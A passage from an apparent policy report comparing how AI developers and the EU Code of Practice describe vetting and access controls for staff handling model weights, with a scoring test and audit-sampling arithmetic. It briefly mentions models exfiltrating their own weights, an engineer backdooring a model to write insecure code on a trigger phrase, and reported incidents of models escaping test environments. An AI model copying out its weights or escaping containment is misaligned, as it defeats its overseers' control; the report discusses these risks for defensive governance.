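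All this describes Amazon's existing controls, in what it calls a "brief summary"; its promises are in the main text. There, Amazon promises to add security measures to protect the weights if a model crosses one of its danger thresholds, but it lists none that deal specifically with staff. It also promises not to deploy the model if the measures turn out to be inadequate, but that does little about insiders, who can steal a model the company never deploys. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found conditions for halting development in eight developers' policies, but not in Amazon's.

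### What a cloud provider's statement covers

Amazon also refers readers to the same appendix when answering questions about its security in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, which the OECD publishes.

One clear advantage of a company-wide statement is that it covers staff who run the machines hosting other developers' models. Oliver Habryka was referring to these staff when he argued that Anthropic was probably not protecting Claude against its cloud providers. Amazon says it gives physical access to its data centres only to "screened personnel" in particular jobs, with specific approvals. Other employees must give a business reason and receive temporary access for a single task. Amazon monitors the sites by video and keeps access records for at least ten years.

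It also separates physical access from access to software, so the people who build and operate a data centre cannot log in to the services running there. A technician who wanted a customer's weights would therefore need an accomplice with a login, or a way to extract the weights from the hardware. This makes theft harder for someone acting alone, but it does not fully address Habryka's scenario. Screening the technicians would not stop a senior executive from letting an espionage team into the building and having the logs altered, as he describes.

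Microsoft's framework covers only the frontier models that Microsoft develops and some that it fine-tunes heavily, so the limits on weight access do not extend to every model that customers store on its cloud. Microsoft very likely has separate rules for its data-centre staff, but the framework does not describe them.

Relying on company-wide security has a disadvantage because cloud services and AI research need different kinds of access. Amazon has removed all human access to the machines behind some of its services, which it can do because its staff don't need to open customers' files to keep those services running. But a researcher debugging a model often needs to work with the weights, as RAND pointed out. Amazon trains its models on hardware designed so that operators cannot get into the main system board, which protects the models from technicians but not from the researchers who train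 them. Amazon's record of protecting customers from cloud staff, even if good, is therefore only partial evidence of how well it protects its models from its own researchers.

### Microsoft includes insiders but not screening

Microsoft promises protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" for any model it rates as high-risk before safeguards, such as one that could help a science graduate make a known biological weapon. This is close to the goal of RAND's SL3. Unlike Anthropic in May 2025, Microsoft does not exclude employees with the most access from the threats it covers. However, "most" may apply to insider threats as well as to cybercrime groups, which would let Microsoft leave some insiders out.

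Microsoft also uses RAND's security levels "as a benchmark" when deciding how well to protect unreleased weights, but it does not choose a level. RAND's measures for SL3 include background checks on all employees, while none of Microsoft's examples of security measures for high-risk models is a check on staff.

Microsoft limits who can access the weights of its strongest models, but exempts the teams that work on core research, safety and security. These teams probably use the weights most, so the limit keeps out the people who need access least. Microsoft does not say how many people are in the exempt teams or how it chooses them. Google DeepMind made a similar exception for its core research team in 2024.

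Another example is testing by people who imitate "relevant threat actors" trying to steal the weights. Microsoft counts insiders among the threats at this level, so some of these tests should start with an employee's access, but Microsoft does not say that they do. For models at the critical level, one above high, it expects to use tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging, and physical limits on how fast data can leave. Those limits could slow down any insider, whatever their background.

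Microsoft encourages employees to report concerns about the framework, anonymously if they wish, and promises to protect them from retaliation. It reinforces this in an annual course on business conduct. Like Anthropic's channels, Microsoft's seem better suited to reporting a breach of policy than a colleague's odd behaviour.

The wording on staff has hardly changed since Microsoft published the first version of its framework in February 2025. METR's quotations from that version contain the same promise about insiders and the same exemption for core research, safety and security teams. In the 2026 revision, Microsoft added two risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and adjusted the framework to new laws, but it did not add screening.

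### xAI's "personnel safeguards"

In its June 2026 framework, xAI commits to maintaining a "Security Goal", a document that names the attackers its defences are designed to stop, including "insider threats", sophisticated criminals and states. xAI says it will review the goal at least once a year. It does not promise to publish the goal, nor does it claim to have met it.

xAI (2025) stated in its August *Risk Management Framework* that its security was sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information, as quoted by METR. xAI probably meant outsiders, although read literally the claim also covers an engineer who steals weights for money. The 2026 wording is clearer about insiders, but it sets a target rather than claiming that xAI's security is already sufficient. The change may date from December 2025, when xAI issued a version to comply with California's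 SB 53.

xAI uses the phrase "personnel safeguards" in a sentence about protecting personal data and users' content. The phrase could mean background checks, but also confidentiality agreements or training, and it is unclear whether the safeguards cover people who work with model weights. For the weights, xAI lists encryption, role-based access, and real-time monitoring to prevent unauthorised transfers. The monitoring could catch an employee copying the weights.

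xAI says it based its security on NIST 800-171, a US government standard for contractors that handle sensitive information. The standard requires screening people before giving them access to a system, which is one indirect reason to think that xAI screens staff. But xAI may not follow every requirement in the standard, and it never mentions this one.

### Cohere, Magic and G42

Cohere lists insider threats among the risks its controls should address. It uses "just-in-time access", similar to the temporary permissions at Anthropic and OpenAI. Cohere restricts access to unreleased weights further, but the passage METR quotes does not explain how.

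Magic will introduce measures based on RAND's 2024 report if it sees evidence that its models are proficient at one of the dangerous tasks in its policy, such as cyberattacks. These measures include dividing up access to its training systems, code and weights. An employee could therefore have broader access to a model before Magic recognises that it is dangerous.

G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, sets security goals at four levels. From the second level up, it should be highly unlikely that "a malicious individual or organization" could get the model weights. That phrase could cover an employee, but G42's examples are state-sponsored groups, organised criminals and terrorists. At the third level, G42 also aims to protect "key algorithmic secrets". Screening staff could matter more for protecting these secrets than for protecting the weights.

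### Meta's "small number of experts"

Meta used to say more about how many people could access its most dangerous models. The first version of its framework, from February 2025, would have limited access to "a small number of experts" for a model at the critical level and "a core research team" for one at the high level. METR quotes both limits.

In version 2, Meta replaced them with "protocols for heightened access controls". The new wording does not indicate how many people will have access or what kind of work they do. Meta now names the officials responsible for the controls at the critical level, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, but gives outsiders less idea of what those officials have to achieve.

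A larger change to the framework may explain this one. A critical rating used to mean that Meta would stop developing the model, and a few experts can look after a model that is not being developed. Under version 2, Meta can continue development if it puts safeguards in place and shows that they reduce the risk enough. Meta acknowledges that strictly limiting access to the weights is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because more of the team needs to work with the model, but it does not explain how it would resolve that conflict. If more people keep their access, how Meta selects and monitors them matters more, and the framework does not cover either.

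Meta promised to justify changes to its framework in a log at the end of the document. The log records the switch from stopping development to continuing it, but not the removal of the limits on who has access.

The company says it maintains a baseline of controls against theft or tampering by "internal and external threat actors", but it doesn't describe those controls. It uses the word "vetted" only for outsiders who receive a model before its general release. In their 2025 documents, Anthropic and OpenAI likewise described checks on customers or suppliers but not on their own employees.

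Meta is also developing a confidential way for employees to report breaches of the framework. All reports will eventually go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee who thought too many people had access to the weights would therefore be complaining to the officials in charge of access. Meta promises protection from retaliation, but it does not mention a way to report concerns outside the company.

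The preparedness reports that Meta publishes when it releases a frontier model could contain more detail. Each is supposed to include an overview of how Meta protects the model's weights from internal and external threats, although Meta may redact trade secrets. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced version 2 of the framework and a preparedness report for a model called Muse Spark.

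### When the weights will be public anyway

Meta has long published the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. A company that does this still has reasons to vet the people who handle its weights, even though an employee has nothing left to steal from a model once its weights are public.

A company may not know whether a model is safe to publish until after testing. Meta plans to test a candidate for open release by training it further on dangerous tasks, to find out what others could make it do. Meta might then decide to keep the weights private, but it would lose that option if an employee leaked them before the tests were finished. NVIDIA, which also publishes many models, promises to "initially" restrict the weights of a frontier model to essential personnel. The word "initially" makes sense if the restriction is meant to protect the weights while the company decides whether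 to publish them.

Tampering is a further danger, and open release makes it worse. Suppose an engineer secretly trains a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Once somebody notices, the company can withdraw the model if it runs only on the company's servers, but if the weights are public, the company cannot repair the copies it does not control. Meta's access controls are meant to prevent tampering as well as theft. Limits on outgoing data would not help, because the engineer takes nothing out. Having a second person review changes would help more, as would screening staff if it identified her in time.

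A company can also publish a model's weights but keep its training methods secret. The staff who know those methods remain worth recruiting after the release. How much this matters depends on how much of those methods the company has published and how far ahead of its competitors it is.

These reasons apply less to a model with no dangerous abilities. For models at its lowest risk level, Meta lets security depend on its release plans. That is reasonable, since strict vetting would achieve little if the company expects to publish the weights within weeks. California's SB 53 makes a similar distinction by requiring developers to describe how they secure "unreleased" weights.

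But Meta also offers models in its products without publishing the weights, and these need protection for as long as they remain valuable. Under its framework, Meta can release a high-risk model only with safeguards that reduce the risk, and when it assesses an open release it must assume that users might train the safeguards away. A model that fails this test could still qualify for release as a closed product. Meta is therefore likely to keep closed the models that insiders could do the most harm by stealing, and it has promised only "heightened" controls for those.

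Mistral and several Chinese developers also publish the weights of powerful models. METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' frameworks included none of them, so it covers only some of the developers for whom these questions matter.

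## Did European and Californian law change what developers say?

European rules very probably shaped OpenAI's statement that its personnel "are screened", and may also explain why Google DeepMind began to mention background checks. Both companies signed the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice, which includes background checks, and both first referred to screening in their frameworks the following spring. California's SB 53 doesn't require screening, but a developer that describes its screening falsely can face a penalty. It is much harder to tell whether either law changed which employees the companies check.

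### Background checks in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. That duty does not mention staff. The measures for staff are in Appendix 4 of the Code's safety and security chapter, which is available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy hosted by a nonprofit. Each entry in the appendix pairs an objective with a measure for achieving it. Four entries come under the heading "Insider threats":

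| Objective | Measure |
|---|---|
| Protect the weights from insiders "attempting to gain work-related access" | Background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased weights or to the systems that manage this access |
| Make staff aware of the risk | Training on recognising and reporting insider threats |
| Reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out | Sandboxes around models |
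| Reduce the risk of sabotage | Checks of training data for signs of tampering |

Sandboxes are on the list because the Code's definition of an insider threat includes AI models. It also covers senior managers, senior researchers, other disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. Anthropic used a similarly wide definition in February 2026, when it set a goal of detecting "insiders (both human and AI)".

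Appendix 4 lists three more staff measures under other headings. Signatories limit how many people can reach the weights through interfaces that lack extra protection, and at least every six months they review who is authorised to use those interfaces. They also carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing" to check whether their defences against insiders work, though the Code does not explain what this involves.

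The rule on background checks covers the people who could do the most harm. In the earlier example of three employees, it would apply to the engineer with standing access and the researcher who can request access, but not to the recruiter. It would also apply to an engineer who runs the approval system but cannot open the weights.

The Code also makes it difficult for a signatory to exclude insiders with access to sensitive resources from the threats it defends against, as Anthropic's voluntary policy had done two months earlier. Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it plans to stop, "including" insider threats, and the glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum. Anthropic could keep a narrower promise in its voluntary policy, but its framework for the EU would have to address these insiders.

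The Code does not define a background check, though. A signatory could check only criminal records, only once, and hire the person whatever it found. The Code's six-month interval applies only to the list of people with permission. RAND's SL3 benchmark is stricter because it covers all employees and requires repeat screening.

### What a signatory can replace, and who finds out

A signatory may replace any measure in Appendix 4 with another that achieves the same objective, for example because its organisation or computer systems are unusual. A rule that nobody can open the weights alone would be a fairly weak substitute for background checks, since the objective is to protect the weights from people who take a job to reach them, and two such people could approve each other's requests. Signatories may also phase measures in as their models become more capable.

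The company must justify any substitution, but only to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It does so in its Model Report, which signatories prepare for each model and which must also list all the security measures in place. The AI Office normally receives the unredacted report by the time the model goes on the market. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) also requires signatories to send the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. The European Commission requires providers to submit both documents through a confidential platform.

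The public gets much less, because the Code commits signatories to publish summaries of the two documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. The published summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of security measures, but one sentence about staff, or possibly none, would meet that requirement.

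This helps to explain why OpenAI's public wording is so brief. The framework it sends to the AI Office may not contain much more, since the Code requires only a high-level description there too. Details of what OpenAI checks are more likely to appear in the Model Report.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California relies more on publication. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Among other topics, the framework must describe the developer's approach to securing unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". A developer therefore has to address theft by its own staff, but it can do so by describing only encryption and access limits, because the law sets no minimum standard and does not mention background checks.

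SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans cover statements made outside the framework. For example, Anthropic states on a web page that its models have two-party controls, and it might face a penalty if that were untrue. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

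Californian law lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers may therefore at least learn that a company has removed a passage about staff. The European Code has no equivalent duty to explain what a public summary leaves out.

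Only California's attorney general can sue under the state's law, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum EU fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

Because SB 53 requires developers to follow the screening procedures they publish, it gives them a reason to describe those procedures accurately but without much detail.

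New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and secure their models, but does not prescribe background checks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53.

### The texts side by side

The security table in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows the Code closely. Its four rows match four of the five parts of Appendix 4, in the same order. Three headings are identical: "Hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", "Insider threats" and "Security assurance". The other differs only in using "weights" instead of "parameters". The remaining part, on general security, has no row of its own.

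Google DeepMind's examples for Security Level 2+ in version 3.1 of its framework overlap with the same part of the Code, although the company did not adopt these headings. The next table compares the measures.

| EU Code, Appendix 4 | OpenAI, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on employees and contractors with actual or likely access to weights | "Personnel (employees and contractors) are screened" | "background checks and ID verification for personnel with sensitive access", as an example |
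| Training on insider threats | "regular training", subject not given | Not among the examples |
| Sandboxes around models | "Model execution is sandboxed" | Sandboxes for handling untrusted inputs, as an example |
| Checks of training data for tampering | Not in the security table | Reviews of training data for tampering, as an example |
| Authorisation to use interfaces checked at least every six months | "regular review" of access controls | No interval given |
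| Fewer people with less protected access | "authorized personnel" only; no limit on numbers | "access restrictions"; no limit on numbers |
| Integrity tests of staff | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each include three of the four insider measures, though Google DeepMind's rule on sandboxes has a different purpose. OpenAI leaves out the checks on training data, and Google DeepMind leaves out staff training. Beyond these measures, OpenAI monitors for anomalous activity, which the Code covers under security assurance, and Google DeepMind suggests teams that work only on insider risk.

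OpenAI's row on insider threats moves from screening people to sandboxing models without explanation. This would make sense if the company was working through the Code's list. The "anomalous activity" OpenAI monitors could well include the behaviour of both staff and models, since the Code treats both as possible insiders.

Both companies are vaguer than the Code in places. OpenAI applies the word "screened" to more people than the Code requires, but it could mean less than a background check. Google DeepMind's phrase "sensitive access" is less specific than the Code's description of who must be checked. Neither company mentions integrity tests. Companies may be especially reluctant to advertise these tests to their employees, or the two companies may have chosen a substitute and explained it to the AI Office.

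### Borrowed words and older habits

OpenAI designates the framework as its public summary under the Code, which shows the Code's influence more directly than the similar wording does. The law evidently led the company to write the document, and the Code supplied much of the structure of its security section.

But the sentence on staff could also have come from ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, under which OpenAI reports that it is certified. The standard has a control called "Screening", which covers background checks before people join and while they work there, and another on security training. OpenAI's sentence covers the same two subjects. A company that already had these controls could have filled in the row on insiders without changing its practices.

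OpenAI probably screened staff before the Code existed, judging by its June 2025 terms for suppliers and press reports of stricter vetting that July. The law therefore seems to have led OpenAI to disclose its screening more than to introduce it.

The evidence is weaker for Google DeepMind. The "well-resourced non-state external actors" in its Security Level 2+ resemble the "non-state external threats" that the Code requires in every Security Goal. The list of examples also combines background checks with sandboxes and checks for tampered training data, as the Code does. But Google DeepMind signed the Code before it published version 3.0 in September 2025, and that version did not mention insiders. The company has not explained why it added them seven months later.

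RAND's 2024 report is a plausible common source, since its SL3 already covered both insiders and organised criminals. The Code's drafters evidently used it. They define non-state external threats as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, which matches RAND's description of a cybercrime syndicate except for the currency. They also name the report as guidance that signatories can compare themselves with. Google DeepMind had used RAND's levels since 2024, so it could have arrived at much of its list without the Code.

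The companies may also have influenced the Code. The chairs of the working groups that wrote the chapter describe nine months of drafting, with several rounds of feedback from providers. Microsoft had promised protection against insider threats by February 2025, and by March Amazon's framework stated that employment there "requires background checks". The drafters may partly have written down what large technology companies already did.

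### Comparing companies that signed with one that did not

If signing the Code led companies to disclose their screening, signatories should mention it more often than other companies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so it has to show another way that it complies with the AI Act.

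Meta's framework of April 2026 does not mention screening, which fits the pattern. Microsoft's framework doesn't either, although Microsoft signed the Code and revised the framework in February 2026 to reflect new laws. The Code lets companies keep most details private, so Microsoft may have told the AI Office about background checks without publishing anything about them. Only one prominent company refused to sign, so the comparison can't show much.

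xAI's case suggests a narrower effect. The "Security Goal" in its June 2026 framework is almost certainly borrowed from the Code, since the term, the capital letters and the purpose are the same. Yet on staff xAI wrote only of "personnel safeguards", so it adopted the Code's wording on whom to defend against but not its wording on how to check employees.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, months after OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their new wording. The companies may have been preparing for that date, but no enforcement action prompted the new wording.

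The first requests for information followed within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said one group of requests dealt with safety and went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. Other requests concerned copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers received requests, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

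The Commission has not published its questions. Mondaq describes the safety requests as covering "physical, human and AI-related risks". Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), summarising a report by Euractiv, says they ask how developers would prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model. Both summaries are second-hand, and neither mentions a question about staff screening. A full answer from a signatory would probably still mention background checks, since they are the Code's first measure against insiders.

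A company can be fined for giving incorrect or misleading information in its reply, so a false account of its screening would be risky even if the public never saw it. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, according to Mätzler. An employee could use it to report that a company skips the checks it claims to make.

On 6 November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that officials were still analysing the replies to the first requests, and that Virkkunen described formal investigations as possible. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the new questions cover how many incidents occurred and how the companies changed their security practices afterwards. The answers could mention changes to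 staff access, but the incidents involved models, not employees, acting without permission. Neither the Commission nor California's attorney general appears to have announced a case against a developer over its claims about staff.

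## How specific are the claims?

In their current statements about staff, none of the main developers specifies when it checks people or what would show that it had done so. Amazon's statement is the most specific, since it requires background checks for every employee. OpenAI's and Google's are about equally vague, but they leave out different things.

### Five questions to ask of a sentence

The test used here is this report's own, not an established standard. A sentence gets one point for each question that a reader can answer from it:

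1. **People.** Whom does the claim cover? "All employees" earns the point, and so does "everyone with weight access".
2. **Check.** What does the company do? A background check counts, as does a second person's approval. "Screened" and "safeguards" don't, because they could mean almost anything.
3. **Timing.** When does the check happen, or how often does the company repeat it?
4. **Binding form.** Does the company state that it does this, or that it will? "May" earns nothing.
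5. **Evidence.** What would show that the company did it? A published completion rate would count.

The test measures how a claim is worded, not how secure the company is. The claim "We look at every new employee's passport on their first day, and our auditor publishes the completion rate" would score 5, but that check wouldn't stop a spy with a genuine passport. A company that vets its staff very well but publishes nothing about it would get no score.

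### Two sentences that score 2

OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework, "Personnel (employees and contractors) are screened and subject to regular training." This sentence scores 2 points. It earns one for people, because employees and contractors include nearly everyone who works there, and one for binding form, because "are screened" is worded as a fact. It earns none for the check, because "screened" doesn't identify one, or for timing, because "regular" describes only the training. It also earns none for evidence, because it mentions none.

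Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives "background checks and ID verification for personnel with sensitive access" as an example. It also scores 2, with one point for saying who is checked, although it doesn't define "sensitive access", and one for naming the checks. It gives no timing or evidence, and it gets no point for binding form because it introduces the example with "may include".

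OpenAI claims to check people, but it could argue that its sentence was accurate even if it only looked at passports. Google's example clearly describes more than a passport check, but Google only lists it as something that a higher level of security might involve, so its sentence would still be true if it checked no one.

To reach 3, OpenAI would have to disclose something about its checks, for instance by replacing "screened" with "subject to criminal-record checks". Google could reach 3 by deleting the word "may", which would disclose nothing new about the checks but would commit the company to carrying them out.

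This scoring gives each question equal weight, but a reader who thinks a non-binding sentence is worthless could make the fourth question a precondition for scoring any points. Google's example would then score 0, and OpenAI's would still score 2.

### Seven developers and the EU Code

The table applies the test to one current sentence or phrase from each of seven developers, and to the EU Code of Practice's measure on background checks. It leaves out Cohere, NVIDIA and Magic because their wording is taken here from METR's December 2025 comparison and may have changed since.

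| Source | Wording | People | Check | Timing | Binding form | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "Employment at Amazon requires background checks" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| EU Code | Background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| OpenAI | "Personnel (employees and contractors) are screened" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
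| Google | "background checks and ID verification for personnel with sensitive access", as an example | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic | "two-party controls, with explicit per-user access validation" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Microsoft | Security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta | "heightened access controls to model weights" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
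| xAI | "personnel safeguards" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the wording from Amazon, OpenAI, Google and the EU Code is clearly about screening. Anthropic's wording is about access, so its score of 2 isn't evidence that the company vets anyone. Anthropic's wording loses the point for people because it doesn't specify which users it means.

Some developer documents are more precise about timing. OpenAI's supplier terms require pre-employment background screening for everyone who will handle its data. That requirement scores 4, while the sentence about OpenAI's own staff scores 2. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections also scores 4 for its account of two-party control, which covers any employee who requests weight access and requires approval "at the time of the request". The web page quoted in the table is more recent but less specific.

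### Where another reader might score differently

Google is the hardest company to score. Another passage in its framework refers to "our baseline controls (such as background checks and access restrictions)". This phrase also scores 2 by itself, because it names a check and describes something Google already does. The two passages together could score 3 if they mean that Google runs background checks on people with sensitive access. But they may describe different checks, so the table scores only the first passage.

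OpenAI could also reach 3 on a generous reading that accepts its security audits as evidence. Its framework lists ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. OpenAI also commits to having key findings from security audits "summarized publicly", in a passage of its Preparedness Framework quoted by AI Lab Watch. But OpenAI doesn't say in either passage that the auditors examined screening, and a general certificate wouldn't show how many engineers it had screened.

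Amazon's score would rise from 3 to 4 if "employment requires" means the check comes before the job starts. The EU Code could lose its point for binding form, since a company that signs may substitute another measure. It could also gain a point for evidence, since the company must list its security measures in a report to the EU's AI Office. Because every score is between 1 and 3, one disputed point can change the order, so the individual columns are more informative than the totals.

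### What published ratings have found

Published ratings of AI developers reveal little about staff vetting, largely because the developers disclose so little about it.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. They used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. For safety frameworks alone, the grades were B- for Anthropic, C+ for OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, C- for Meta and D for xAI.

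None of the 37 indicators is about screening staff. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess "cybersecurity investments to protect model weights" because companies rarely disclose them. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

The experts' material on safety frameworks also omitted most of what the companies had written about screening. It covered OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but not the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had announced six days before the cut-off. It included Google's recommendation of Security Level 2+ for several dangers, but its summary of Google's safeguards didn't mention background checks. A company's grade for its safety framework therefore doesn't reliably show how clearly the company describes its vetting.

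Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the research nonprofit SaferAI, made a more detailed assessment in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 51 percent, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

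The study covers measures against theft of the weights in its part on treating risks, where the median was 21 percent. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. They also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word. Google's "may include" has the same problem. The study predates both Google's wording on background checks and OpenAI's on screening. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the 2025 percentages may no longer match them.

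SaferAI lowered Anthropic's rating in 2025, partly because the company had narrowed its commitments on insider risk days before releasing its Claude 4 models. The drop also reflects a change in SaferAI's method, which had become more detailed since the previous round.

AI Lab Watch, a project that has scored AI companies on safety, found OpenAI's security principles too general to judge. It wanted companies to report results instead, such as skilled testers having tried a particular attack and failed. According to the Future of Life Institute, the site was last updated in September 2025, so its scores also predate the new wording on screening.

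Specific claims are easier to criticise, which gives companies a reason unrelated to security to stay vague. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders. It argues that the exclusion probably covers many people, and that a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to the many outsiders who could hack one of them. The post could make this argument because Anthropic had defined the people it excluded. Microsoft's "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" might exclude just as many people, but nobody outside the company can tell.

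### The case for vagueness

The main argument for saying little is that details help attackers. When Anthropic published its planned ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, it said it had kept the description high-level to avoid "compromising our defenses against potential threats". If a company announced that it checked only the last seven years of criminal records in an applicant's home country, a foreign intelligence service could choose a candidate whose only conviction was older or in another country. An employee who knew exactly how much copying would trigger an alert could stay just below that amount.

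Controls also change. Google expects the measures it uses to reach each security level "to evolve substantially". A company that promises a particular check may have to keep running it after finding a better one, or revise its framework before switching. If it does neither, it could face financial penalties under California's SB 53.

Exact commitments can also turn trivial lapses into breaches. In a review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of model tests three days after a three-month deadline. It said the delay had allowed better tests, and it extended the interval to six months. A company that promised to repeat background checks every two years could similarly breach its commitment if one engineer's check ran a few days late.

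That example also supports the case for precision, because without a stated interval there would have been no missed deadline to report. Readers can see that a three-day delay hardly mattered, and would presumably judge a three-month delay differently. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is uncertain, but they point out that it limits what outsiders can assess before something goes wrong.

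### What a company could disclose at little cost

The argument for secrecy is much stronger for some details than for others. A company has good reason to hide which behaviour triggers an alert, where it has placed fake weights, and which findings would disqualify an applicant. It would reveal little by publishing the share of people with weight access who have passed a check, the general types of check, and how often it repeats them.

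The types of check are hard to keep secret, because applicants usually have to consent to a background check and supply the information for it. A spy who applied for a job would learn roughly what it involved, and former employees already know. A company could disclose that it checks identity, criminal records and employment history without explaining how far back it looks or how it weighs the results. OpenAI already publishes its requirement that suppliers run background screening and verify identities. Similar wording about its own engineers seems unlikely to be more dangerous.

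A renewal period is slightly more useful to an attacker, because a compromised employee could use it to estimate how long she has before the next check. The company could reduce that advantage by adding random checks. RAND's published advice already includes a six-month interval for screening people with access to model weights, so an attacker could reasonably expect a similar interval at a company that follows it.

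Coverage rates are the most sensitive of the three. If a company announced that 98 percent of the people with access to model weights had passed a check in the past two years, a recruiter for a foreign state wouldn't learn who the other 2 percent were. But if the figure were 60 percent, the recruiter would know that unchecked staff were easy to find. The company could report a figure that low to a regulator first and publish it after closing the gap.

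Changes to controls are a weaker reason for silence, because companies revise their frameworks anyway. Anthropic changed its policy twice in April 2026, and OpenAI has promised to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework. A company could also describe its current checks in a dated report without promising to keep them. Or it could follow AI Lab Watch's suggestion and report a result, such as "testers with an ordinary engineer's credentials could not copy the weights". A thief would learn very little from that about how the defences work, and the company could still replace any of them.

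## Can anyone outside the company check the claims?

Nobody outside the main developers appears to have published evidence that confirms or refutes a claim about staff screening. Auditors and regulators may have seen such evidence but have not made it public. Court cases against insiders show more about how companies monitor employees than about how they vet them.

### The evidence one claim would need

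Suppose a company says it has screened everyone who has access to its model weights. OpenAI's statement that its personnel "are screened" implies this. To check it, an outsider would need four things:

1. A complete list of people with access, including those who can request it temporarily and administrators who could grant it to themselves.
2. The screening rule: what the company checks, for which jobs, and which findings would bar someone from access.
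3. Dated results for each person. A check completed in March does not support the claim if the engineer could already open the weights in January.
4. Records of exceptions, with the name of whoever approved each one and the date it ended.

The outsider would then compare the lists to check that everyone with access has a dated result that satisfies the rule. Anyone without one is a counterexample, even if a manager approved an exception.

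An outsider would find it hardest to establish that the first list is complete, because reading it doesn't show who is missing. Managers compiling the list could leave out a contractor, or an engineer who changed teams and kept her old permissions. The outsider would do better to take the names from the system that grants access, then check the access logs for anyone who opened the weights but isn't on the list.

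### What a random sample would miss

Auditors often test a sample instead of everyone. Suppose 200 people have access to model weights, the company never screened 10 of them, and an auditor picks 30 of the 200 at random. The chance that the first person picked was screened is 190/200. If that person was screened, the chance for the second is 189/199, and so on. Multiplying all 30 fractions gives the chance that the auditor misses all 10 unscreened people, which is about 19 percent.

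The table gives the chance of missing every unscreened person for other numbers.

| Unscreened people among the 200 | Sample of 30 | Sample of 50 | Sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 75% | 50% |
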